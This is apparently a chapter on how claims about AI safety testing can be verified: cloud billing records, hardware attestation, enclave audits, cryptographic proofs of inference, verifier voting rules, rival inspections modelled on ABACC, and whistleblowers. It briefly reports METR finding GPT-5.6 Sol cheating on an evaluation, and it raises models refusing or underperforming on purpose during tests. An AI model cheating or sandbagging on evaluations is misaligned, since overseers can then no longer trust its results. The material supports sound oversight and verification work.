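Evidence from machines could reduce reliance on auditors who may have friends, donors or future employers in the AI industry. Some of this evidence already exists. Cloud providers rent out many of the computers that AI developers use, and for billing they record who rented which chips and for how long.

### What a cloud provider can see

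*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers should keep such records for policymakers, verify what their customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Without reading anything confidential, a provider can often tell what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it uses. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. When a model serves the public, the load rises and falls with demand over the day. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers.

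A provider can estimate the amount of computing from its own bills:

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{top speed} \times \text{share of top speed achieved} \times \text{time}.$$

A cloud provider's records put an upper limit on how much computation a customer performed on its machines. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. Running at full speed the whole time, the chips would perform about $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The provider may not know their average speed, but if it was 40% of the maximum, the total was about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations.

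A cloud provider's records can't rule out that the customer did more computing elsewhere. If the developer had split the work equally among three providers, each would have seen about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and none would have known that the total was over the threshold. Some developers also own their data centres. Google trains its Gemini models in its own, so no outside provider has records of that work.

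Providers also know little about the content of a job, because contracts and encryption often keep them from inspecting it. To a provider, training a model on chemistry looks much like training it on French. The records don't show whether the model passed its biology tests or which filters were on at a given time.

Cloud bills are hard for one side to fake, because the customer checks for overcharging and the provider checks for undercharging. These checks don't help if both want to mislead a regulator, and the large providers have reasons to want their AI customers to succeed. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another \$250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed \$8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 and supplies much of its computing. Google also owns part of Anthropic, and in October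 2025 it agreed to supply the company with up to a million of Google's AI chips.

A provider with a 27% stake shares in the developer's gains without any bribe. In the earlier condition for deterring a false report, $pL \geq kG$, its share $k$ would be at least 0.27. If a clean report is worth \$200 million to the developer, the provider gains \$54 million, plus whatever it earns from extra computing. With a 5% chance of exposure, deterring the provider would require a potential loss of about \$1.1 billion. Microsoft could well lose that much if banks and governments stopped believing its records, but few evaluators have nearly that much to lose.

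The providers also compete with their customers, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop AI models. Google might benefit if OpenAI's use of its cloud looked suspicious. A regulator would be safer relying on raw records from several providers than on each provider's summary.

### How a chip reports what it is running

Remote attestation can supply some of the detail that billing records lack. It relies on an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a server is running a particular version of a developer's software, including its filters:

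1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hospital's computer sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the random number. It uses a secret key that the maker has built into it and that software can't read out. The random number proves that the report isn't a copy of last month's.
4. The server also sends a certificate, in which the maker vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
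5. The hospital's computer checks both signatures and the random number, then compares the fingerprint with that of the version it expects.

The model's weights often load after the software, so the report has to include their fingerprint as well. A match shows which software is running, but not whether it is any good. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles into a program with that fingerprint, which is the problem Thompson and Wheeler worked on.

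The hospital no longer has to take the developer's word for what the server runs, but it now has to trust the chip's maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, points out that the method requires trust in the company that designs and makes the hardware and in how it manages its keys. A maker that certified a key held outside a genuine chip could make any software look approved. Chip makers can also have a financial interest in AI developers. In November 2025 Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, announced it would invest up to \$10 billion in Anthropic.

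The hospital also relies on whoever holds the machine. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that people with physical access to a machine could extract attestation keys from widely used chips. Intel responded that its products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this type, and SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position.

That is a reasonable answer for a business that rents a server from a reputable cloud provider and mainly fears remote hackers. It is much less reassuring in AI oversight, because the company under examination may own the building that houses the servers. The workshop summary mentions enclosures that block physical tampering or at least record it. Somebody independent would have to install and inspect these enclosures, so the arrangement would again depend on trusting a person.

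### A test that neither side can read

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want developers to see the test questions, since a developer could train its model on the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave as neutral ground:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software, creates an encryption key and proves by remote attestation that the key is its own.
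3. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. This goes into a transparency log.

Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which loads only a model whose fingerprint matches the audited one's. Each answer comes with a signed link to the test result. If a customer receives instructions for making a poison, she can show a regulator that they came from the model that passed the audit.

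Thieves can't steal a model's weights from an evaluator that never holds them, which would weaken one of the reasons companies give for limiting access. A government could also test a model with secret questions about weapons without revealing the questions to the developer.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave, which ran on an ordinary processor, with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

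| | Enclave | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for the ordinary processor without the enclave.) A test that used five million tokens would cost \$290 instead of \$6 and take about a month instead of seven hours, so time is a bigger obstacle than money at this scale. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to cut the extra cost to about five times.

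Memory is a harder limit. The enclave could hold only a compressed version of the model, which probably explains part of its lower score on general knowledge. A compressed copy might therefore look safer in a test of dangerous knowledge than the model customers get. The largest models need several terabytes of memory, and according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current secure hardware generally isn't practical for them.

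Releasing only a score also hides the model's behavior, which is what an evaluator most needs to see. METR, for example, could discover GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only by examining what the model had done. A score alone could also hide that a model refused half the questions. The agreed code could flag refusals and suspicious answers inside the enclave, but only the kinds its developers had anticipated.

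Amazon makes the hardware in this prototype and also runs the cloud. If an Anthropic model were audited on the same system, the signature would come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose whose signature to believe. But a flaw in any one of these systems could leak the weights and the questions.

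### Proving which model gave an answer

With cryptographic proofs, a customer doesn't have to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment, and each answer comes with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof doesn't reveal the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine such proofs into evidence for a model's score on a whole test.

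It may seem impossible to check a huge calculation without repeating it. A much older check shows how randomness can help. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Working out the product in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

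$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes about three million steps. If $C$ is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time, so repeating it 20 times with new random columns leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. The checker must keep $r$ secret until the other side has handed over $C$, because someone who knew $r$ in advance could prepare a wrong $C$ that passes.

This simple test requires the checker to see $A$ and $B$, which for a language model would include the secret weights. Newer systems use cryptography to hide them. They also derive the random challenges from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose easy ones and the customer doesn't have to be present.

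Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype of this kind, on 2 November. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter Meta model. The table combines measurements from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

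| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one Nvidia H100 chip | About 110 tokens per second for 24 requests at once, 17 for a single request |
| GPU time compared with just running the model | About 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof on an ordinary processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
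| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve can prove a single request of about that length in roughly a minute.

Proving every answer would still take far too much GPU time. FlashProve creates its proofs after the answers are given, though, so an auditor could demand proofs for a random few. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of a million answers, the chance that all 1,000 chosen answers were genuine would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. The provider would need to record every answer in a form it couldn't change after learning which ones the auditor had picked.

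*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks randomly chosen parts of each calculation instead of proving the whole. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on Llama 2 7B and an image-recognition model. The guarantee is weaker, because the sample may miss a small alteration.

The limit of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, is a bigger problem for safety work. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises used budgets of up to 100 million tokens. FlashProve could confirm which model answered a short biology question but couldn't yet cover a long task by an AI agent in one proof.

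FlashProve also needs checking. Anthropic's Claude helped to write it, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. FlashProve has two programs for checking its proofs, a fast one and a slow reference version in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. Anyone who distrusts both can write a third, since the code and specification are public. The program that creates the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A mistake there shouldn't lead a sound checker to accept a false proof, but it could leak information about the weights.

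Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress". According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), there were no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

### Apple's public list of server software

Attestation is already in use on a large scale. Apple's phones and computers handle some AI requests themselves and send harder ones to a server system called Private Cloud Compute. In 2024, Apple promised to publish every version of the server software in a transparency log. According to Apple, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), a device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in that log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that Apple staff must have no special access to the servers, even in an emergency, and that an attacker must not be able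 to single out one user's data.

This has an advantage over most AI evaluation, where nothing happens automatically when a check fails. If a server can't prove what it is running, the phone doesn't send the data, and the owner doesn't need to have heard of attestation. An AI company could use the same method for safety filters by listing the approved versions and having customers' software refuse to connect to any server that can't prove it is running one.

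But Apple designs the servers' chips, writes their software and writes the phone software that checks the servers. Outside researchers can examine the published software, which makes it risky for Apple to put a backdoor in it, but the chips are harder to examine. Private Cloud Compute moves the root of trust from Apple's day-to-day conduct to its hardware and the phone's software, which fewer people can change.

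The list also has to be public for outsiders to benefit. Google runs a similar service, Private AI Compute. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a Google document saying that a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". This check can stop a tampered server from joining Google's system, but outsiders can't repeat it without those values.

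### Showing that nothing ran elsewhere

A proof of inference shows that a calculation took place, but it can't rule out others. A developer could supply valid proofs for its public model while running an unfiltered copy elsewhere.

To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for everything the chips in a building did. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record traffic on a data centre's network. The records get a fixed fingerprint before anyone chooses which to examine, so the operator can't change them afterwards. Inspectors then pick some at random and rerun the work on isolated computers. If one response in 1,000 came from a model that wasn't on an approved list, checking 3,000 random responses would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

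Rerunning the work to check it is hard because a GPU can get slightly different results from the same model and question, for instance by adding the numbers in a different order. Inspectors need a way to tell these differences from cheating. They could also measure the building's power use, which gives a rougher picture but reveals fewer secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes another proposal that tests what is in the chips' memory. Inspectors would fill the spare memory with random data, then ask for parts of it back. If the chips could promptly return any part, there would be little room for a hidden model.

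All of these methods work only in buildings the inspectors know about. They can't find a stolen copy of a model on a computer in another country, or a data centre that a developer could be keeping secret. Chip sales records, electricity bills and employees who speak up are more likely to reveal a secret data centre.

### Which of the six links can these tools settle?

The table shows what mature versions of these tools could settle about each of the six links in the claim about biological-risk tests and safeguards.

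| Link | What the tools could settle | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right tests | Which test the evaluator used | Whether it measures the danger |
| Proper running | That the agreed test ran on a given model and produced the score | Whether the model refused, cheated or underperformed on purpose |
| Same model | That an answer came from the weights the evaluator tested | Little, if the evaluator recorded the fingerprint |
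| Safeguards on | That the approved filter was part of the server's software | Whether the filter works well enough |
| No other copy | How a known data centre used its chips | Whether there are other data centres or stolen copies |
| Unaltered report | That nobody changed the text after its fingerprint entered a log | Whether the company influenced the text before then |

Proofs of inference would help the third link most. The researchers who tracked OpenAI's model names couldn't tell whether the model behind a name had changed, but with these proofs they could have. An FDA inspector or a hospital technician could check a proof as well as METR could, without anyone's permission.

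In the earlier example, where each link had a 95% chance of holding, making the third, fourth and sixth links certain would raise the chance that the whole claim holds from 74% to about 86%. Better cryptography wouldn't remove most of the remaining doubt, which would be about whether the tests were right, whether the testers interpreted the model's behaviour correctly and whether there was another copy.

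Even before proofs become cheaper, a developer could record a fingerprint of each model's weights and filters in a public log on the day of release, at almost no cost. Evaluators could include the same fingerprints in their reports. If a court or regulator later obtained the files, it could check within minutes whether they were the ones the evaluators had tested.

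## Which arrangements of verifiers resist capture?

Even with perfect cryptography, parts of a safety claim would depend on people's judgement. A company that wants a false claim accepted has to win over some of those people. The trust topology determines how many and which ones. In the table, "corrupt" includes captured verifiers.

| Topology | Who must be corrupt for a false claim to pass | Who can block a true claim | How a failure comes to light | Who can expel a bad verifier |
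|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | The only link that sees the evidence, or the last link | Any link | A higher link looks at the evidence itself | The link above it; nobody for the last link |
| One central verifier | That verifier | That verifier | An accident, a leak or a court case | Whoever appoints it, usually a government |
| Any one of several suffices | Any one of them | Only all of them together | Someone compares their verdicts | Whoever keeps the list of accepted verifiers |
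| Several must agree | As many as the rule requires | Any one if all must agree; otherwise a few together | The verifiers disagree | Whoever keeps the list |
| Circle of mutual review | One verifier and its reviewer | The verifier | The reviewer reports it, and risks a harsh review in return | The other members |
| Rivals inspect each other | The rival's inspectors | The rival | The rival gains by exposing it | A third party, if there is one |
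| Public record | Nobody, if no competent reader looks | The record's operator, by refusing an entry | Any reader can report it | Users who stop relying on the record |

A chain of verifiers may be weaker than it looks if they all start from the same document. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report, and so did METR. But all the reviewers started from the report, so if its writers had overlooked an incident, the reviewers could have missed it too, unless they had another way to learn of it.

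Adding a verifier at the top of the chain also gives a dishonest company another target. If the public reads only a state agency's verdict, the company only has to win over the agency, however strict the auditor below it was. FAA managers, for instance, overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Where one verifier's approval is enough, as with web certificate authorities, each added verifier makes it easier to get a false claim accepted, though no single verifier can block a true one.

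### Three verifiers and three voting rules

Suppose three verifiers check a claim, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured. Captured verifiers approve a false claim and the others reject it. The chance that the claim passes is then

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

if one approval is enough,

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

if two must approve, and $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ if all three must.

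Verifiers also make honest mistakes. If each wrongly refuses 10% of sound claims, the strictest rule, which requires all three to approve, blocks more than a quarter of them. In the last column of the table, half of each verifier's risk of capture is assumed to come from one shared cause that affects all three or none, such as a company's power to end all three verifiers' access.

| Rule | False claim passes | Sound claim blocked | False claim passes if half the risk is shared |
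|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% |
| Two must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to refuse a sound one. If one claim in ten is false, requiring three approvals instead of two would block 81 more sound claims for each extra false claim it stopped. That may be justified when accepting a false claim would release a catastrophically dangerous model, but far too strict for a routine update. A refusal also need not be final, because the developer can return with better evidence.

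A shared cause of capture removes most of the benefit of unanimity. A false claim now gets past all three verifiers 5.0% of the time, about 50 times as often as before and almost as often as it gets past two. Requiring a third approval would block about 290 more sound claims for each extra false one it stopped. It would make more sense to keep the two-out-of-three rule and replace one verifier with another that doesn't need the company's permission to work.

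All these figures apply only if the developer doesn't choose the three verifiers. If it can pick lenient ones, the chance of capture will be much higher than 10%.

### When verifiers hear different stories

A vote among evaluators means little if they are judging different facts. A developer might tell one evaluator that a filter was on in August and another that it was off. A corrupt evaluator might also lie to colleagues about what the developer said. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this problem in computers, using a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. The loyal generals must all attack or all retreat, but some generals are traitors.

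A commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and the first can't tell which. If he always obeys the commander, he will do the right thing whenever the commander is loyal. But the second lieutenant has to follow the same rule, so a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

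A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders. A single lying lieutenant can't outvote the other two. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants all have the same list of orders, so they make the same choice. Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least $3m + 1$ members to cope with $m$ traitors, so more than two-thirds must be loyal.

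Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge a signed order, the two lieutenants can show each other what they received, and two contradictory orders signed by the commander prove that he is the traitor. The loyal generals can then agree on a plan however many traitors there are.

AI developers could likewise sign what they tell each evaluator, and evaluators could compare the statements. METR came close to this when it published OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Any other evaluator can now check whether OpenAI told it the same thing. If a confidentiality agreement forbids such comparisons, evaluators, like the two lieutenants, cannot tell whether they were all told the same thing.

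The two-thirds figure applies to parties who exchange unsigned messages in private, and is not a general rule about how many honest members a committee needs. If five commissioners hear the same testimony in the same room and decide by majority, three honest ones who agree are enough.

Agreement also doesn't make the commissioners right. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method only guarantees that every processor uses the same values. If a developer gives all its evaluators the same falsified training records, they will agree on a falsehood. The theorem also takes the number of traitors as given. When all the evaluators depend on one company, all of them could be traitors, and no voting rule works in that case.

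### How Argentina and Brazil check each other

A verifier who would suffer if the claim were false is harder to capture. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil both had nuclear facilities that international inspectors couldn't examine, and each worried that the other might build a bomb. They first inspected each other's facilities in November 1990, according to a timeline in NEI Magazine. In July 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

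Each plant in Argentina and Brazil keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors from the other country check those accounts by weighing the material, taking samples, and examining seals and cameras. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 112 inspections that year, plus 61 visits to check information about the facilities, and concludes that both countries kept to their agreement.

To hide missing uranium, Brazil would have to corrupt inspectors from Argentina, the country that had the most reason to fear a Brazilian bomb. An Argentine inspector who reported the bribe would probably be praised at home.

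But two rivals can share an interest in leniency. Both countries wanted to keep the right to use nuclear propulsion, for example in submarines, and such propulsion makes it harder for inspectors to account for all the fuel. If only the two of them had done the checking, a neighbour such as Chile could not have told honest inspections from a private bargain.

Partly for this reason, the two countries and ABACC signed an agreement in December 1991 with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, notes that the agreement gives the IAEA its own responsibilities. A false claim therefore has to get past both a rival and a third party. The two agencies often inspect together and share some equipment, which saves money but gives them some of the same weaknesses.

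In 2004, Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant in Resende, saying it was protecting its technology. Under a compromise, inspectors could check the pipes and the uranium going in and out, while screens hid much of the machinery.

### Could AI developers inspect each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a modest form of mutual verification in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's already released models, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But it found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more likely than o3 to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

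OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. It also reported that Claude did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions. OpenAI thus published both unfavorable and favorable results about a competitor's models.

The tests also showed how a rival could be unfair by accident. In one scenario, Claude's score matched o3's only after OpenAI's researchers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. A less careful rival might have published the raw score. A company under inspection should therefore have the right to respond to a rival's findings before publication, though not to remove them.

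A rival's tests can also be too easy. OpenAI's testers had designed some of the conversations to defeat OpenAI's own models, so replaying them on Claude could miss weaknesses that only Claude had. Both companies also relied on the science of alignment evaluations, which Anthropic's team called "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. A year later, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the science behind outside evaluators' tests as well.

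This is only a small precedent for mutual inspection. The companies had already released the models, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so bad news about its older models could do little commercial harm. Neither company could examine the other's internal models or records, or test again without an invitation. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had come close to agreeing on testing each other's AI.

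Developers could copy ABACC more closely by setting up a joint agency and lending it experts, who would inspect only companies other than their own. A government institute could inspect alongside them, as the IAEA does with ABACC. Lending experts would ease the shortage of evaluators, because the developers employ many of the people who understand the most capable models.

The developers' motives differ from Argentina's, though. OpenAI might win customers by exposing a fault that only Anthropic's models had. If it found a fault that all advanced models shared, publishing it could bring regulation or a public backlash against OpenAI too. Rivals are therefore more reliable at exposing one company's carelessness than a danger common to the whole industry.

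A serious objection is that inspectors on loan would take secrets back to a competitor. A rival could also train a model on the thousands of answers it collected during testing. Secure enclaves, like Resende's screens, could limit what inspectors see, letting a rival run its tests without seeing the weights. For inspections that need people to read records or interview staff, the agency could bar inspectors from development work for a year afterwards, but few researchers would want to fall a year behind.

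### Competition law and the companies' own standards body

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an inspection agency would give them a convenient place to make such agreements. They might coordinate release dates, or fail a newcomer's model to keep it off the market. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes his personal view that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

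He spoke days after Amodei asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Mutual testing restricts competition much less than a joint slowdown would. The 2025 tests went ahead without an antitrust exemption. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief said the company didn't need one for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

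Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed using the annual defence bill to create a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about subjects such as biological threats and loss of control over AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). With or without an exemption, companies could defend mutual inspection more easily if the agreement excluded prices and release dates and if a public official attended the meetings.

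Rivals are less useful as a check when they write the rules together than when they inspect each other. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), SAFA would set qualifications for outside auditors, and METR's head, Beth Barnes, is among the people considered as its scientific advisers. The organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on their list.

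SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to the SEC, which can reject its rules and overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without a similar overseer, the companies could control who is allowed to audit them. For example, an evaluator that had just criticised a Google model might need approval from a body that Google helped to found.

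### Could governments do it?

In principle, American and Chinese inspectors could examine each other's data centres, with a third party alongside them. Argentina and Brazil had an easier task because their inspectors could weigh nuclear material. Relations between the two countries had also improved so much during the 1980s that each president had visited the other country's enrichment plant before formal inspections began. Inspectors can't weigh an AI model, and a copy can leave the country over the internet. They would have to rely on records of what the chips did, and they could check those records only at data centres they knew about.

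A rival's findings are also easy to dismiss as propaganda. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official would have had little reason to take CAISI's word for it. Because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, a laboratory in a third country could repeat the tests. The two governments could start with repeat tests of this kind, since neither would have to admit an inspector.

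### The six-link claim under three arrangements

Return to the six-link claim about biological-risk tests and safeguards. The table shows what would probably happen to a fault in each link under three arrangements:

- In the chain, an auditor chosen by the developer checks whether it followed its own safety plan, and a state agency reads a redacted report, much as in Illinois.
- In the panel, three evaluators whom the developer didn't choose run their own tests, and two must approve.
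- In the rival system, developers inspect each other and record fingerprints of their models, filters and reports in a public log.

| Faulty link | Chain | Panel | Rivals with a public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tests | Missed if the developer's plan was too weak | Probably caught if the evaluators use different tests | Caught unless the rivals share the blind spot |
| Proper running | Probably caught in the records | Caught when the evaluators run their own tests | Caught when the rival repeats the tests |
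| Same model | Caught only if the auditor compares versions | Missed if all three receive the same special copy | Caught if servers can prove which logged model they run |
| Safeguards on | Caught if they are off during the audit | Caught if they are off during the tests | Often caught, because rivals can test the public service all year |
| No other copy | Probably missed | Probably missed | Probably missed |
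| Unaltered report | Missed if the change is in a redacted passage | Caught if the evaluators may publish separately | Caught if the log recorded the original first |

The panel handles the first two links well, but a developer could deceive all three evaluators by giving them the same unrepresentative model. Adding a public log would fix much of that problem and cost little. None of the arrangements would reliably find an unfiltered copy on a server that the developer had kept off every list. The employees who set up that copy are the people most likely to know about it.

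### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers inside an organisation can expose a false claim even when every official verifier has approved it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Whistleblowers can also expose misconduct by a verifier. The audit firm KPMG learned from an internal source that its staff had obtained the inspection plans of its regulator, the PCAOB.

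A company can work out which evaluator to win over, but it can't easily tell which employee will talk. If 20 people know about a hidden copy and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance that at least one will. The figure would be lower if they all feared the same boss or believed the same excuse. Even so, a deception that needs more helpers is usually harder to keep secret.

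Speaking up can end a career. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Money can also encourage people to speak up. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which makes it easier to risk a well-paid job.

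Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, and many see only a small part of what happened, so somebody has to investigate what they report. They also can't reveal a danger that nobody in the company has noticed. Apollo, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI, works under terms that limit what it can publish from conversations with staff, so an OpenAI employee with a serious worry would be better off if they could go to a regulator or a court as well as to Apollo. The same is true of an evaluator's own staff if they think a manager has softened a report.

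### When the government is the captured party

Most of these arrangements depend on a government to appoint the central verifier, license the auditors or protect the whistleblowers. A government may want a false clean report because its army uses the model, or to keep its own companies ahead of foreign ones. It may also want a false bad report about a company whose leaders it dislikes.

The Chinese report on SAFA also says that the White House had drafted an order to create a public-private AI regulator. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. There are respectable arguments against a new regulator, so officials may have found the objections convincing. But outsiders can seldom tell whether an industry has persuaded officials or captured them.

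Governments can also pressure evaluators. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was expected to demand information from all three organizations within weeks. The investigation concerned possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The news came a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord.

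Evaluators have to obey the law, and there is no evidence that the FTC was punishing METR for its findings. But an investigation that is a nuisance for OpenAI could take up much of a small nonprofit's time. An official who wanted an evaluator to be less critical could threaten to investigate it, much as a company could threaten to end its access.

Dividing the government's powers makes this kind of capture harder. One body could appoint evaluators and another could pay them from a compulsory levy, while the evaluators kept the right to publish without either body's consent. Evaluators could also send each report to two governments at once, such as those of the United States and a European country. A minister who wanted to suppress a finding would need the help of a foreign government with different interests. The public would still depend on one government's honesty about findings too dangerous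 to send abroad, such as a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen.
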